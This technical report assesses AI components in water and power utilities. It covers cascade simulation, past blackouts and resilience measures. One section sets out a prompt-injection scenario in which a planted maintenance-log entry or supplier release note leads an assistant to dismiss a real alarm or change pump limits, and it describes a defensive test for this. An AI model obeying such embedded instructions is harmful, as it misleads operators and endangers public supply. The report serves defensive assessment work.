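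Where AI changes control logic, CISA recommends safety thresholds, alternative sensors or set points at which a person must step in. It also suggests that software thresholds can shift from fixed values to anomaly detection as an operator's processes mature. Keeping the fixed values alongside anomaly detection seems safer, because an attacker may be able to evade a learned detector.

When testing a filter, the assessor must give the filter and the controller the same false reading. A simulation that falsifies the controller's input but gives the filter the true reading will make almost any filter look effective.

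### From a maintenance log to a command

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the operator's question and the documents it has looked up as one run of text, and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from the rest.

Suppose the waterworks has an assistant that searches maintenance logs and supplier manuals. An intruder with a contractor's stolen password adds an entry to the pump's log. The entry is mostly an ordinary note about a worn bearing, but it includes an instruction for any assistant reading the log to describe the high-level alarm as faulty. Three weeks later the alarm sounds, and an operator asks the assistant about it. The assistant finds the entry and answers that the alarm has a known fault, although the intruder has not tampered with the sensor, the PLC or the model.

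A supplier's document can have the same effect. If an agent reads release notes before it schedules maintenance, a sentence planted in the notes could make it request a higher stop level for the pump. A check on the sender would not catch this, because the notes come from a company that the utility trusts.

The table shows how the possible harm grows with the agent's permissions.

| Permission | What a planted instruction could cause | What could still prevent harm |
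|---|---|---|
| Read documents and answer questions | False advice or a missing warning | An operator who checks the gauge |
| Open work orders | A crew sent away from the real fault | The supervisor who assigns crews |
| Change the pump schedule | A tank that is too full or too empty | The PLC's fixed limits |
| Change the PLC's limits | Overflow or loss of supply | The float switch, for overflow only |

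A utility can reduce the risk by separating these permissions so that the agent that reads logs and outside documents has no access to commands. If it has to pass something to the scheduler, it can send a single number, which the scheduler checks against a fixed range. An attacker could still influence the number but could not send a new instruction.

### The official position, and what a test can show

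CISA and its partner agencies warn against using language models for safety decisions because the models tend to invent answers. The agencies also list prompt injection among the security risks specific to AI, but solving it would not remove the reason for this warning.

The agencies accept some use of language models, but they want operators to limit how much AI actively controls without a person involved. They also advise logging an AI system's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them apart from actions by staff or other machines.

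An assessor should treat an assistant's advice on whether to ignore an alarm as a safety decision. If the assistant explains away the high-level alarm, the operator still decides what to do, but an operator who has no other source at three in the morning will probably accept the explanation. The assistant should show the original log entry with its author and date.

Shi and colleagues built a similar system for investigators. Their language-model auditor searches OT logs from several devices for signs of attack and links each finding to specific log entries, which a person then checks. Given a few worked examples, it detected 77.78 per cent of the attacks in the Sherlock benchmark. It is useful to someone with thousands of entries to read, but relying on it alone would be risky because it missed more than a fifth of the attacks. The detection rate also doesn't measure whether the auditor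 would follow an instruction planted in a log, which is important because Shi and colleagues list forged logs among the attacker's aims.

A utility can test its own assistant on a copy of the system, with every command tool replaced by a dummy that only records requests. The assessor plants harmless instructions in each type of document that the assistant reads, such as a request to include a particular word in the answer, and counts how often the assistant follows them. Because the same question can produce different answers, the assessor needs to repeat each test many times. If the assistant never follows the instruction in *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*, or 3 per cent for 100 trials.

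Even this figure applies only to the wording the assessor tried, and an attacker can keep trying new wording. It is safer to assume that some instruction will eventually work. The assessor can then have the dummy tools request the worst action each permission allows, and check in a plant simulation whether the PLC's limits and the float switch contain it.

### Comparing the three

| Component | How quickly harm can follow | Chance that a person corrects it | Evidence |
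|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Usually hours, because a schedule comes first | Good, if someone reviews the schedule | Several simulations, some with real market data |
| Learned controller | From the next control step | Poor, unless an independent limit buys time | Several simulations, mostly on standard test networks |
| Language-model assistant or agent | As soon as someone follows the advice, or at once if the agent can send commands | Depends on permissions and on whether staff can check the source | A benchmark for finding attacks in logs, and official guidance |

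The attack experiments on forecasters and controllers were all simulated, and none tested a model running an operating utility. Kortmann and Cramer did use real German prices, and Shi and colleagues timed their defence on actual computer hardware. In several of the experiments, the attackers also had complete knowledge of the model, which few real intruders would have.

Omissions in a simulation matter more when a controller passes a test than when it fails. If a controller overfills a simulated tank, the utility has enough reason to install a float switch, which is cheap and useful anyway. But a controller may pass only because the simulation left out the condition that would have caused trouble. CISA therefore advises operators to test first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems with actual hardware connected, and only then in production. The production stage could begin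 with several months, including at least one storm, in which the controller only records what it would have done while the existing PLC program continues to run the pump.

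## Tracing how one misled component can start a cascade

A wrong forecast at the waterworks causes harm at one tank, but in a power grid the harm can spread, because when one line goes out of service, its electricity shifts to other lines and may overload them. An assessor therefore has to trace a model's mistake beyond the first piece of equipment it affects by simulating the whole network with the mistake included.

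### The N-1 rule

Grid operators guard against cascades with the N-1 rule, which requires a network to keep working after the loss of any single major element, such as a generator or a line. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains how North American operators apply it. They prepare for the worst single loss, which also covers the milder ones. After a loss, they identify the new worst case and have at most 30 minutes to get the grid ready to survive it. In a few areas, such as some large cities, operators prepare for two losses at once.

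Control centres check the rule with a program called contingency analysis. It starts from the latest state estimate, removes one element at a time, and looks for overloads or unsafe voltages, so an error in the estimate makes the results wrong too.

### Four lines and a wrong rating

To find out what happens after a loss, the simplest cascade programs repeat a short calculation:

1. Remove the failed element.
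2. Recalculate the flow through everything that remains.
3. Disconnect whatever is now overloaded.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing else is overloaded, then count the customers without power.

Imagine four identical lines that run side by side from a group of power stations to a city. Each is rated at 85 megawatts (MW). If the lines carry *F* megawatts in total and *n* of them are in service, each carries *F*/*n*. The N-1 rule requires the flow to fit on three lines, so

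*F*/3 ≤ 85, or *F* ≤ 255.

On an ordinary day the operator schedules 240 MW. Losing a line leaves 80 MW on each of the others, and they hold.

Suppose the utility uses a learned model to forecast the lines' ratings. This is a reasonable use of AI because wind cools a line, and a cooler line can carry more power. An attacker falsifies the wind data, and the model forecasts a rating of 88 MW for the next day. The operator multiplies this by three to get a secure limit of 264 MW and schedules that amount. To everyone in the control room, the schedule appears to obey the N-1 rule.

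| Total flow | Lines in service | Load on each line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 MW | 4 | 60 MW | Holds |
| 240 MW | 3 | 80 MW | Holds |
| 264 MW | 4 | 66 MW | Holds |
| 264 MW | 3 | 88 MW | All three trip |

The grid can withstand either the bad forecast or the lost line alone, but the two together cut off all 264 MW. A rating error of less than 4 per cent was enough to cause this. The two faults might coincide only rarely by chance, but an attacker who can choose the timing makes the combination much more likely.

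The calculation overstates the danger in one respect, because a line slightly over its rating heats up gradually. The operator might have several minutes to cut the flow by 9 MW, back to 255 MW, and save the rest. But the control-room screen uses the same false rating of 88 MW that caused the problem, so it shows three lines at 88 MW each and no overload.

Even at 240 MW, the operator must act after the first line is lost. The flow now has to fit on two of the three remaining lines in case another fails, so the secure limit drops to 170 MW and the operator has half an hour to shift or cut 70 MW.

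### Counting paths or calculating flows

Four parallel lines share a load equally, but a real network doesn't, and researchers disagree about how much electrical detail a cascade model needs.

Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, used almost none. They treated a network as nodes joined by links and had every pair of nodes exchange one unit along the shortest path between them. The load *L* on a node is the number of shortest paths that pass through it, and its capacity is

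*C* = (1 + *α*)*L*,

where *α* is the spare margin. When a node fails, the shortest paths change, and any node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails as well. In these terms, the four lines need an *α* of at least one third to survive the loss of one. They have 0.42 at 240 MW and 0.29 at 264.

Motter and Lai found that removing one heavily loaded node from a map of the western US grid left less than half of it connected, even when every node could carry twice its normal load. Removing a node at random did not cause a large cascade. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applied the same method to the British grid and found overloads far from the original fault. This is a good reason to simulate more than the area around the misled component.

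The weakness of the method is that electricity does not follow the shortest path. It divides among all the available routes, with more going where the electrical resistance to it is lower. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters. They used a standard 300-bus network and 40 areas of the eastern US grid, and compared measures based on the network map alone with a cascade model based on the DC power-flow equations,

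*Pᵢ* = Σ (*θᵢ* − *θⱼ*)/*Xᵢⱼ*.

Here *Pᵢ* is the power that enters the network at point *i*, the *θ*s are phase angles, and *Xᵢⱼ* is the reactance (opposition to alternating current) of the link from *i* to *j*. After each failure, the program recalculated the flows and advanced to the moment when the next overloaded link would trip. Larger overloads tripped links sooner. If the grid split into islands, the program adjusted the generators in each one, shut some down if necessary, and then cut off customers until supply matched demand.

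The map-based measures and the flow model showed similar trends on average but often disagreed about individual failures. One map-based measure, the share of generators that customers could no longer reach, had a correlation of only 0.48 with the size of the blackout. Many failures that cut off less than a tenth of these connections still caused very large blackouts. In the flow model, the most damaging attack removed the points that carried the most power, while the map-based measures ranked other attacks first. A utility that relied on the map could therefore spend its money on the wrong substations.

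OPA, another flow model, also starts from DC equations, but it shifts generation to relieve overloads before any more lines trip. Overloaded lines trip with a set probability. OPA can also simulate years of growing demand and line upgrades, so it is suited to studying how often large blackouts happen as well as how one unfolds.

*Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* (2013) notes that map-based models need far less data than more detailed ones, while full AC models are the most accurate but often take too long when there are many failures to test. A utility that already runs a state estimator probably has the data for a more detailed model, so using a DC model for the first pass and an AC model for the worst cases seems a sensible compromise.

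### When a grid and its communications need each other

None of these models includes the computers that run the grid, although the grid depends on them and they depend on its electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) represents this mutual dependence with two networks of equal size, in which each power station is paired with one communication node and the two depend on each other. A node in either network works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected part of its own network.

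A failure can then bounce back and forth. Losing some power stations shuts down their communication partners, which isolates other communication nodes, which shuts down more power stations. For randomly connected networks in which each node has *k* links on average, Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that both networks collapse once the surviving share of nodes falls below

*p* = 2.4554/*k*.

A single network falls apart when fewer than 1/*k* of its nodes survive random failures, where *k* is the average number of links per node. With *k* at four, it falls apart only after three quarters of its nodes have failed, but a linked pair of networks collapses after about 39 per cent have. The pair also collapses abruptly, from nearly a third of the original nodes working just above the threshold to almost none just below it.

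They also found that a few highly connected hubs make a single network more robust against random failures but make a linked pair of networks more fragile, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

An assessment of a real utility should not use the model's exact thresholds, because real grids aren't randomly connected and equipment often keeps working after it loses contact with its control centre. The Polish wind and solar farms kept generating in December 2025 after the grid companies lost contact with them, but under the model's rules they would all have stopped. The model does show why the assessor needs to ask what each piece of equipment does when its partner fails. A battery, or a controller that keeps its last safe setting, breaks the loop.

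### Ohio, 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in northern Ohio, where the company FirstEnergy ran the grid and a regional coordinator, MISO, oversaw it. The table is based on the timeline of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

| Time | In the control rooms | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator gives a bad result because it treats a disconnected line as being in service | |
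| 13:07 | An analyst has fixed the problem but forgets to turn automatic operation back on | |
| 13:31 | | A large generator near Cleveland shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program stalls, and nobody notices | |
| 14:54 | FirstEnergy's backup server fails after taking over the stalled program | |
| 15:05 | | A major line touches a tree and trips at 44 per cent of its rating |
| 15:32 | | Another trips on a tree at 88 per cent |
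| 15:41 | | Another trips on a tree at 93 per cent of its emergency rating |
| 15:42 | An operator tells FirstEnergy's computer staff that the alarms are not working | |
| 16:04 | MISO's tools are fully automatic again | |
| 16:06 | | The wider cascade begins |

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, investigators found no sign of deliberate tampering, and the blackout spread from Akron across much of the north-east within seven minutes.

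None of the three lines was overloaded when it tripped. A program that disconnects lines only when they exceed their ratings would have kept all three in service and predicted no cascade. A cascade simulation must therefore include other causes of failure and allow them to affect several lines together, as overgrown trees did here. The second line tripped about 26 minutes after the first, and the third less than 10 minutes after the second. The rule allows 30 minutes to prepare for the next loss, which is of little use when the same cause can take out another line sooner.

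The alarm failure mattered because the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was running normally, and the system had nothing to warn them that its alarms had failed. When a neighbouring company phoned about a line that had briefly tripped, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report. Most of the system was still collecting valid readings, so the operators could have found the trouble by checking their screens, but they had no reason to look.

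Investigators later simulated the afternoon's events with the generator near Cleveland in service. Even with the first line out, none of the further single losses they tested would have pushed any line past its emergency rating. Such simulations are useful in any assessment because they show which missing component left the grid exposed.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organisations, and rejects blaming a tree or an alarm program at all. That is fair as a judgement of responsibility. For a simulation, it means that the dependency graph should include tree-cutting schedules and who phones whom, as well as the lines and servers.

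### Spain and Portugal, 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, led the investigation. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage. The chair of ENTSO-E's board said that nothing pointed to a cyber attack, according to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

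The cause involves reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it. It does no useful work, but it affects the voltage. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators can absorb it and hold the voltage down. When a generator that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises, and protective devices may disconnect the next generator to prevent damage.

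The cascade in Spain began at 12:32:57 with the loss of 355 MW near Granada. Nineteen seconds later, 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, followed within about a second by 928 MW across five provinces. By 12:33:21, the peninsula had lost all its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. Emergency systems in Spain and Portugal automatically cut off customers, the standard response when a grid is short of generation. This could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage, and cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

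Generators can disconnect one after another, like the lines in the four-line calculation, but because of rising voltage instead of rising load. In this example, all the figures are invented except the limit of 435 kilovolts (kV), above which generators disconnect. Four generators each lower a grid's voltage by 6 kV, from 450 kV with none running to 426 kV with all four. Losing one raises the voltage to 432 kV, which is still safe. On a day when the lines are more lightly loaded, the voltage with all four running is 430 kV. Losing one then raises it to 436 kV, which disconnects a second generator and raises it to 442 kV, and the remaining two soon disconnect as well. The load on the lines may be falling the whole time, in which case a program that checks only for overloaded lines would report that the grid was getting safer.

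Spain's rules allowed up to 435 kV on the 400 kV grid, and generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, according to Meyer-Tien in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. That left a margin of at most 5 kV, and some generators disconnected at lower voltages. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) puts the voltage on the grid side of the Granada transformer at 417.9 kV when its protection acted. A simulation would therefore have needed the protective devices' actual settings, rather than those in the rules, to reproduce even the first step of the cascade.

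Calculations that morning had found the grid N-1 secure, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said the events went far beyond what the N-1 rule covers. It said it had planned the day, as always, assuming that every generator would follow the voltage rules, and it blamed plants that didn't. ENTSO-E identified a wider set of causes. Some conventional plants fell short, but most renewable plants ran in a mode that could not respond to voltage, and staff had to manually connect the reactors that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, only 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected.

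ENTSO-E's version seems more convincing, since a rule that lets most plants run without responding to voltage is a weakness even if everyone obeys it. The N-1 calculation may have been done correctly, but like the 264 MW schedule, it depended on equipment behaving as assumed. Under either account, assessors should use measured behaviour in simulations where records exist, and include a run in which the generators provide less support than promised.

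Official thresholds can also hide this kind of failure. Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds, but the European scale for classifying incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, according to an extract from ENTSO-E's final report in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that ENTSO-E had also traced a blackout in North Macedonia to high voltage.

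### Adding the AI's mistakes to the simulation

An ordinary cascade program keeps one set of numbers for the condition of the grid. To include AI, the assessor needs a second set that records the grid's condition as it appears in the control room's data and models. The program uses the true set to calculate what overheats or disconnects, and the second set to determine what the control room and its models do. In the four-line example, the rating is 85 in the true set and 88 in the second. A program with only one rating cannot simulate the effects of that error.

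The assessor can then easily simulate wrong inputs by changing the numbers used to compute the schedule, as in the test of a forecaster, and applying the resulting schedule to the true grid. The changes should include both deliberate falsification and simple errors, such as the outdated line statuses that twice disabled MISO's state estimator in 2003.

A model can also receive the right data but act too late or do the wrong thing. At 264 MW with one line gone, the flow must fall by 9 MW before the others trip. The assessor can delay the model's response by one minute, then five, then ten, and record which delay first causes customers to lose supply. The 2003 timeline includes a real case, in which a neighbouring company saw that the third line was in danger and asked for 350 MW of relief, but the line tripped before anyone could arrange it. To test wrong actions, the assessor makes the model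 take the most harmful action its permissions allow, such as sending more power down the overloaded lines.

The simulation should be able to make all copies of a model fail at once. For example, suppose three towns beyond the four lines use the same demand forecaster, and on a day with 240 MW flowing, a faulty update leads each town to draw 8 MW more than planned. If only one town had the fault, the flow would be 248 MW, below the secure limit of 255 MW. With all three, it is 264 MW. A simulation that gives each forecaster an independent chance of error would hardly ever include the case where all three fail together. The simulation should also be able to make a backup fail from the same fault as the main system. FirstEnergy's backup server failed 13 minutes after it took over the stalled alarm program from the main server.

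The last fault to add is a loss of visibility during recovery. The assessor freezes some of the believed numbers and has the operators, or a program that imitates them, choose their next steps from those. In 2003, some of FirstEnergy's screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. The computer staff also restarted the main server, checked that its programs were running and thought they had fixed the problem, although the alarms were still frozen. An AI component that restarts with old data could cause the same false confidence, so the simulation should include a period after each restart when the model appears to work but gives wrong results.

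### Running the grid and its communications together

Delays and lost readings depend on the communication network, which may itself have lost power in the cascade. Joint simulation, or co-simulation, connects a program that calculates electrical flows to one that simulates messages. At each step, the grid program calculates the grid's true state and passes sensor readings to the communication program, which determines which readings arrive and when. The control-room models respond to the readings that have arrived, and their commands travel back through the communication program to the equipment.

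In the four-line example, suppose that the control room now has the correct rating, that one line fails while 264 MW is flowing, and that the others will trip after 12 minutes. Readings normally arrive within seconds, a model recommends a cut in output within a minute, and a power station takes 8 minutes to make it. The cut is therefore complete after about 9 minutes, 3 minutes before the other lines would trip. But if the fault also disconnects the power to a radio mast with a dead battery, the control room learns of the failure by phone after 6 minutes. The cut is then complete after 15 minutes, 3 minutes after the other lines trip.

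Neither program would show this by itself. In the grid program, the control room would know about the fault at once, and the communication program would show a six-minute gap in the readings but no damage.

The two programs have to stop at agreed times to exchange data, and the interval between exchanges can change the result. The Iberian cascade went from the Granada loss to the separation from France in 24 seconds. If the programs exchanged data once a minute, the whole event could fall between two exchanges, and the simulated control room would then get its first warning after the blackout. Short intervals slow the simulation, so it is reasonable to use long ones until something fails and short ones after that.

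*Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems* (Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos, 2026) combines physical damage, operations, computer systems, weather and economic conditions into a single resilience index. The paper applies the index to a 39-bus network in three scenarios inspired by the Polish attacks. Cascading and simultaneous failures reduced resilience nearly eight times as much as an isolated failure did, and outside pressures such as weather brought the total to 46 times. The direction of this result is believable, but its size is harder to use because the index is built to include amplification between its parts, and the result depends on how strong the researchers made that amplification. A utility would learn more from one joint simulation of its own network that measures the megawatts lost.

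### Searching when there are too many combinations

A network with 600 elements has 179,700 possible pairs of failures, about 36 million groups of three and more than 5 billion groups of four. If each simulation takes a tenth of a second, the pairs take five hours and the groups of three about six weeks. The groups of four would take almost 17 years, even without simulating AI faults or different weather conditions.

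Assessors can start by repeating the ordinary N-1 check once for each AI fault. With 40 faults and 600 runs per check, this takes 24,000 runs, or 40 minutes of computing. It would find the four-line failure, because it tests the loss of each line while the wrong rating is in force. Assessors can use the dependency graph to choose larger groups of components to fail together, such as all those that rely on one supplier or lie in the path of one storm.

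Random sampling is a poor way to find dangerous combinations of failures. If one combination in 10,000 is disastrous, 1,000 random trials have about a 90 per cent chance of missing them all. Random trials also understate the damage from a targeted attack. In simulations by Hines and colleagues, removing ten random points from a network blacked out 20 per cent of demand on average, while removing the ten that carried the most power blacked out 72 per cent.

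To look for deliberate attacks, the assessor can treat the search as an optimisation problem. The aim is to find the set of faults *S* that causes the greatest loss of supply,

max *L*(*S*), with at most *k* faults in *S*.

A common shortcut is to find the worst single fault, keep it, add whichever fault does the most further harm, and continue. This can miss the combinations that an assessor most wants to find. In the four-line example, neither the wrong rating nor the lost line cuts anyone off on its own, so *L* is zero for both and the search has no basis for choosing either.

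Scoring the margin as well as the loss solves this. The margin is the secure limit minus the actual flow. On the ordinary day it is 255 − 240 = 15 MW. The wrong rating alone changes it to 255 − 264 = −9 MW, and the lost line alone changes it to 170 − 240 = −70 MW. Customers still have power in both cases, but a negative margin means the grid could no longer survive another loss, so the search keeps both faults and tries them together. The program must calculate the margin from the true ratings, because the believed ones would give 264 − 264 = 0 and make the schedule look just acceptable.

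There may be fewer dangerous places than the number of combinations suggests. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) cites Yang, Nishikawa and Motter's conclusion that small vulnerable sets of components determine large cascades in power grids. If the same few power lines keep appearing in the worst results, the assessor can search more thoroughly around them.

The assessor should rerun the worst combinations from the fast search in an AC model with realistic voltages and protection settings, along with a sample of the combinations that looked harmless. Only that sample can reveal the Iberian kind of error, in which the fast model omits the mechanism that causes the blackout. If even one of the sampled cases fails in the AC model, the fast model is the wrong filter and the assessor has to repeat the search with a better one.

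## Measuring the loss of service

A cascade simulation shows which equipment fails and when. To choose between two safeguards, a utility also needs to know how much service its customers would lose with each.

### The performance curve

A performance curve is a graph of the share of normal service delivered before, during and after a disruption. Many engineers call it a resilience curve, but *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends the plainer name because the vertical axis usually shows performance. If *Q*(*t*) is the share of normal service at time *t*, the loss between the start of the disruption, *t*₀, and full recovery, *t*₁, is

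*L* = ∫ (1 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*, from *t*₀ to *t*₁.

The loss of service is the area between the resilience curve and the line that marks normal service. The idea comes from earthquake engineering. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces it to 2003 work by Bruneau and colleagues, who treated the area as a triangle formed by a sudden drop in service and a steady recovery.

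Suppose an attack cuts a utility's service to 60 per cent of normal for 2 hours, and service then returns to normal at a steady rate over 4 hours. The first 2 hours contribute 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to the loss. During the recovery, the shortfall averages 0.2 as it shrinks from 0.4 to zero, so it contributes 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The total is 1.6 service-hours, the same loss as a complete outage of 1 hour 36 minutes.

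Now suppose the operators normally plan a recovery with an AI tool, but after the attack they no longer trust it. They check every step by hand, and the recovery takes 10 hours instead of 4. The loss is

0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 service-hours.

The attack did the same damage in both cases, but operators' loss of trust in the tool made the outcome 75 per cent worse. *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026) includes the area between two curves among its resilience measures. Here that area is 1.2 service-hours, the amount of service that would be saved in this event if operators could still trust the tool.

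The curve should show the service customers receive rather than the condition of the equipment. *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) changes the earthquake measure in this way. If the waterworks' PLC stops when the tank is 5 metres deep and staff repair it in three hours, a curve of the pump's output may fall to zero, but a curve of the water supply stays at 100 per cent because the tank holds about four hours' supply. A curve of remote control over the Polish wind and solar farms would have fallen sharply in December 2025, while a curve of their production would have stayed flat, since CERT Polska found no effect on production.

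The normal level of service has to be what customers would have used at that hour without the disruption. If a fault limits a town's water supply to 100 cubic metres an hour, nobody loses anything at night, when the town uses 60, but half the demand goes unmet during a morning peak of 200. *Network resilience* (2020) lists a measure that uses both an actual and a target performance curve, and a target that follows daily demand would account for this difference.

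### Why one number is not enough

Very different events can have the same loss.

| Event | Lowest level of service | Time until full recovery | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete outage | 0% | 1 hour 36 minutes | 1.6 |
| Drop to 60%, then steady recovery | 60% | 6 hours | 1.6 |
| Slight shortage | 98% | 80 hours | 1.6 |

Most customers might not notice the slight shortage, but the complete outage could be dangerous for a hospital. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of disruptions on metro lines, groups the usual measures into magnitude, duration, integral and rate. In the example with the distrusted AI tool, the magnitude of the drop is 40 percentage points either way. The duration doubles from 6 to 12 hours, the integral rises from 1.6 to 2.8, and the rate of recovery falls from 10 percentage points an hour to 4.

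None of these measures shows who loses service. Service at 60 per cent could mean that every home has a weak flow, or that 4,000 of 10,000 homes have no water while the other 6,000 are unaffected. In the second case, if crews start reconnecting homes after 2 hours and work at a steady rate, the 4,000 homes wait 4 hours on average and the last one waits 6. With the distrusted tool, the average wait is 7 hours and the longest is 12.

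Some analysts would give a hospital extra weight in the total, but then a reader can't tell how much of the score comes from the outage and how much from the weight. It is clearer to draw separate curves for hospitals and other customers who can't wait for service to return.

A single curve also describes only one event. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) argues that a set of curves shows more about a system's capacity to cope, because a system may respond well to one kind of disruption and badly to another. *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* therefore calculates the loss for many sampled failures and reports the average and the spread.

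The spread matters most when a design usually works well but occasionally fails badly. Suppose a utility simulates 100 storms. With local controllers, it loses 1.6 service-hours in every storm. With a central learned controller, it loses 0.5 in 95 storms and 20 in the other five. The central controller has the lower average,

(95 × 0.5 + 5 × 20)/100 = 1.475,

but its average over the worst five storms is 20, compared with 1.6 for the local controllers.

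*Network resilience* describes another approach, which is to calculate the probability that the loss of performance and the recovery time both stay within acceptable limits. If the five bad storms exceed those limits, the central controller scores 95 per cent. It would get the same score if each of those storms caused a loss of 200 service-hours instead of 20, so the utility should also report the size of the worst losses. A risk curve shows both by plotting the likelihood of each level of loss.

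### One index for five kinds of trouble

Some researchers try to combine all of this, and more, in one score. The most ambitious recent attempt is the index that Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos published in June 2026. They searched the literature on power grids, narrowed 18,460 records to 120 studies and sorted them by which of five dimensions of resilience they covered: physical, operational, digital, climatic and economic-regulatory. About 81 per cent of the studies covered only one or two dimensions, and none covered all five. No study examined how cyber and climatic problems interact, which assessors of hybrid threats most need to understand.

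To fill this gap, they built an index in which a higher score means greater harm. Each dimension gets a score *D*, which is zero if nothing is wrong and at most about 1. The physical, operational and cyber scores form the core,

*M* = (*D*phy + *D*op + *D*cyb)/3 + *γ* · *D*phy · *D*op · *D*cyb.

The first part is an ordinary average. The second part, the coupling term, is large only if all three scores are high, and the weight *γ* determines how much it counts. The weather and economic scores then multiply the core:

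Index = *M* · (1 + *D*clim) · (1 + *D*econ).

The researchers tested the index on a simulated 39-bus grid with 10,610 megawatts of capacity, of which nine solar plants supplied 1,500. In the mildest scenario, an attacker shut down one solar plant. In the next, the attacker disconnected six plants and cut their communications while demand was 25 per cent above normal. In the worst, which also included economic and regulatory pressures, the attacker disconnected all nine plants during extreme winter weather.

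| | One plant | Six plants | Nine plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity lost | 190 MW | 1,115 MW | 1,500 MW |
| Physical score | 0.127 | 0.743 | 1.000 |
| Operational score | 0.214 | 0.705 | 0.799 |
| Cyber score | 0.056 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| Average of the three | 0.132 | 0.705 | 0.933 |
| Product of the three | 0.0015 | 0.349 | 0.799 |
| Coupling weight *γ* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weather multiplier | 1 | 1 | 1.765 |
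| Economic multiplier | 1 | 1 | 1.992 |
| **Index** | **0.132** | **1.054** | **6.090** |

Dividing 6.090 by 0.132 gives the 46-fold increase that Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos report.

### Where the 46-fold increase comes from

Much of the increase comes from choices in the formula. The researchers set *γ* to 1, rather than estimating it from data, because that puts the coupling term on the same scale as the average. They also published results for other values, and the increase is about 25-fold when *γ* is 0 and about 131-fold when it is 5.

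The weather and economic multipliers together multiply the worst score by about 3.5 (1.765 × 1.992). The other two scenarios have no such multipliers. Removing the researchers' choices one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Version of the index | Worst score divided by mildest |
|---|---|
| As published | 46 |
| No coupling term | 25 |
| No weather or economic multipliers | 13 |
| Neither | 7 |

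The researchers calculated the weather multiplier by dividing the severity of each weather condition by a reference value, for example −25°C by −30°C, and averaging the results for temperature, snow, wind and ice. Weather may well make an attack several times worse, but this calculation assumes the size of the effect instead of measuring damage in the simulation.

The economic score has a more serious problem. It compares the €47.1 million cost of the attack with the €10.8 million that prevention would have cost. The cost of the attack includes only €0.14 million for electricity that customers did not receive, because the researchers counted a loss of about 6,000 megawatts for only the 10.67 seconds they give for the collapse. At their price of €8,000 per megawatt-hour, a blackout of that size would cost €48 million per hour. The attack's cost also includes a €10 million fine, so a larger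 fine would make the grid look slightly less resilient even if no more customers lost power.

The physical score is also easy to misread because it is the share of *solar* capacity lost. It reaches its maximum when all nine solar plants are disconnected, although they provide only 14 per cent of the grid's capacity.

Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos also calculate a loss integral, but they leave it out of the index. Their performance curve shows the grid's frequency and how closely its generators stay in step over 15 seconds, rather than the service customers receive. The losses in the three scenarios are 0.0305, 1.008 and 4.719, so by this measure the worst scenario is about 155 times as bad as the mildest, not 46 times.

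Even that ratio depends on when the calculation stops. The grid collapsed in both of the larger attacks, and the formula treats performance after a collapse as zero, so each extra second adds 1 to both losses. If the calculation had run for another minute, the losses would have been about 61 and 65, and the two collapses would have looked almost equally bad. An assessor should continue the curve until service returns, or at least state where it stops.

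### The reply, and the comparison with Poland

Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos anticipate the objection to the coupling weight, *γ*, and reply that it changes the size of the scores but not their order. In their tests, the three scenarios kept the same order for every value of *γ* they tried from 0 to 5. They describe the index as a way to compare scenarios rather than an absolute score.

The reply is correct for these scenarios, but it is a weak defence of the 46-fold figure, because the ratio has little meaning if only the order is reliable. The order was also never in much doubt, since each scenario is worse than the one before on all three core scores.

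The order can change with *γ* when the scenarios are less alike. Suppose one event causes severe physical and operational trouble but doesn't affect the computers, with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0. Another causes moderate trouble everywhere, with scores of 0.55 for each. The averages are 0.60 and 0.55, so the first event looks worse when *γ* is zero. When *γ* is 1, the second event looks worse because its score rises to 0.72 while the first stays at 0.60. The order switches when *γ* is about 0.3. The researchers' proof excludes such cases because it assumes that the average and the product rank the scenarios in the same order. A utility deciding whether to prepare for a storm or a combined attack could easily face one of these cases.

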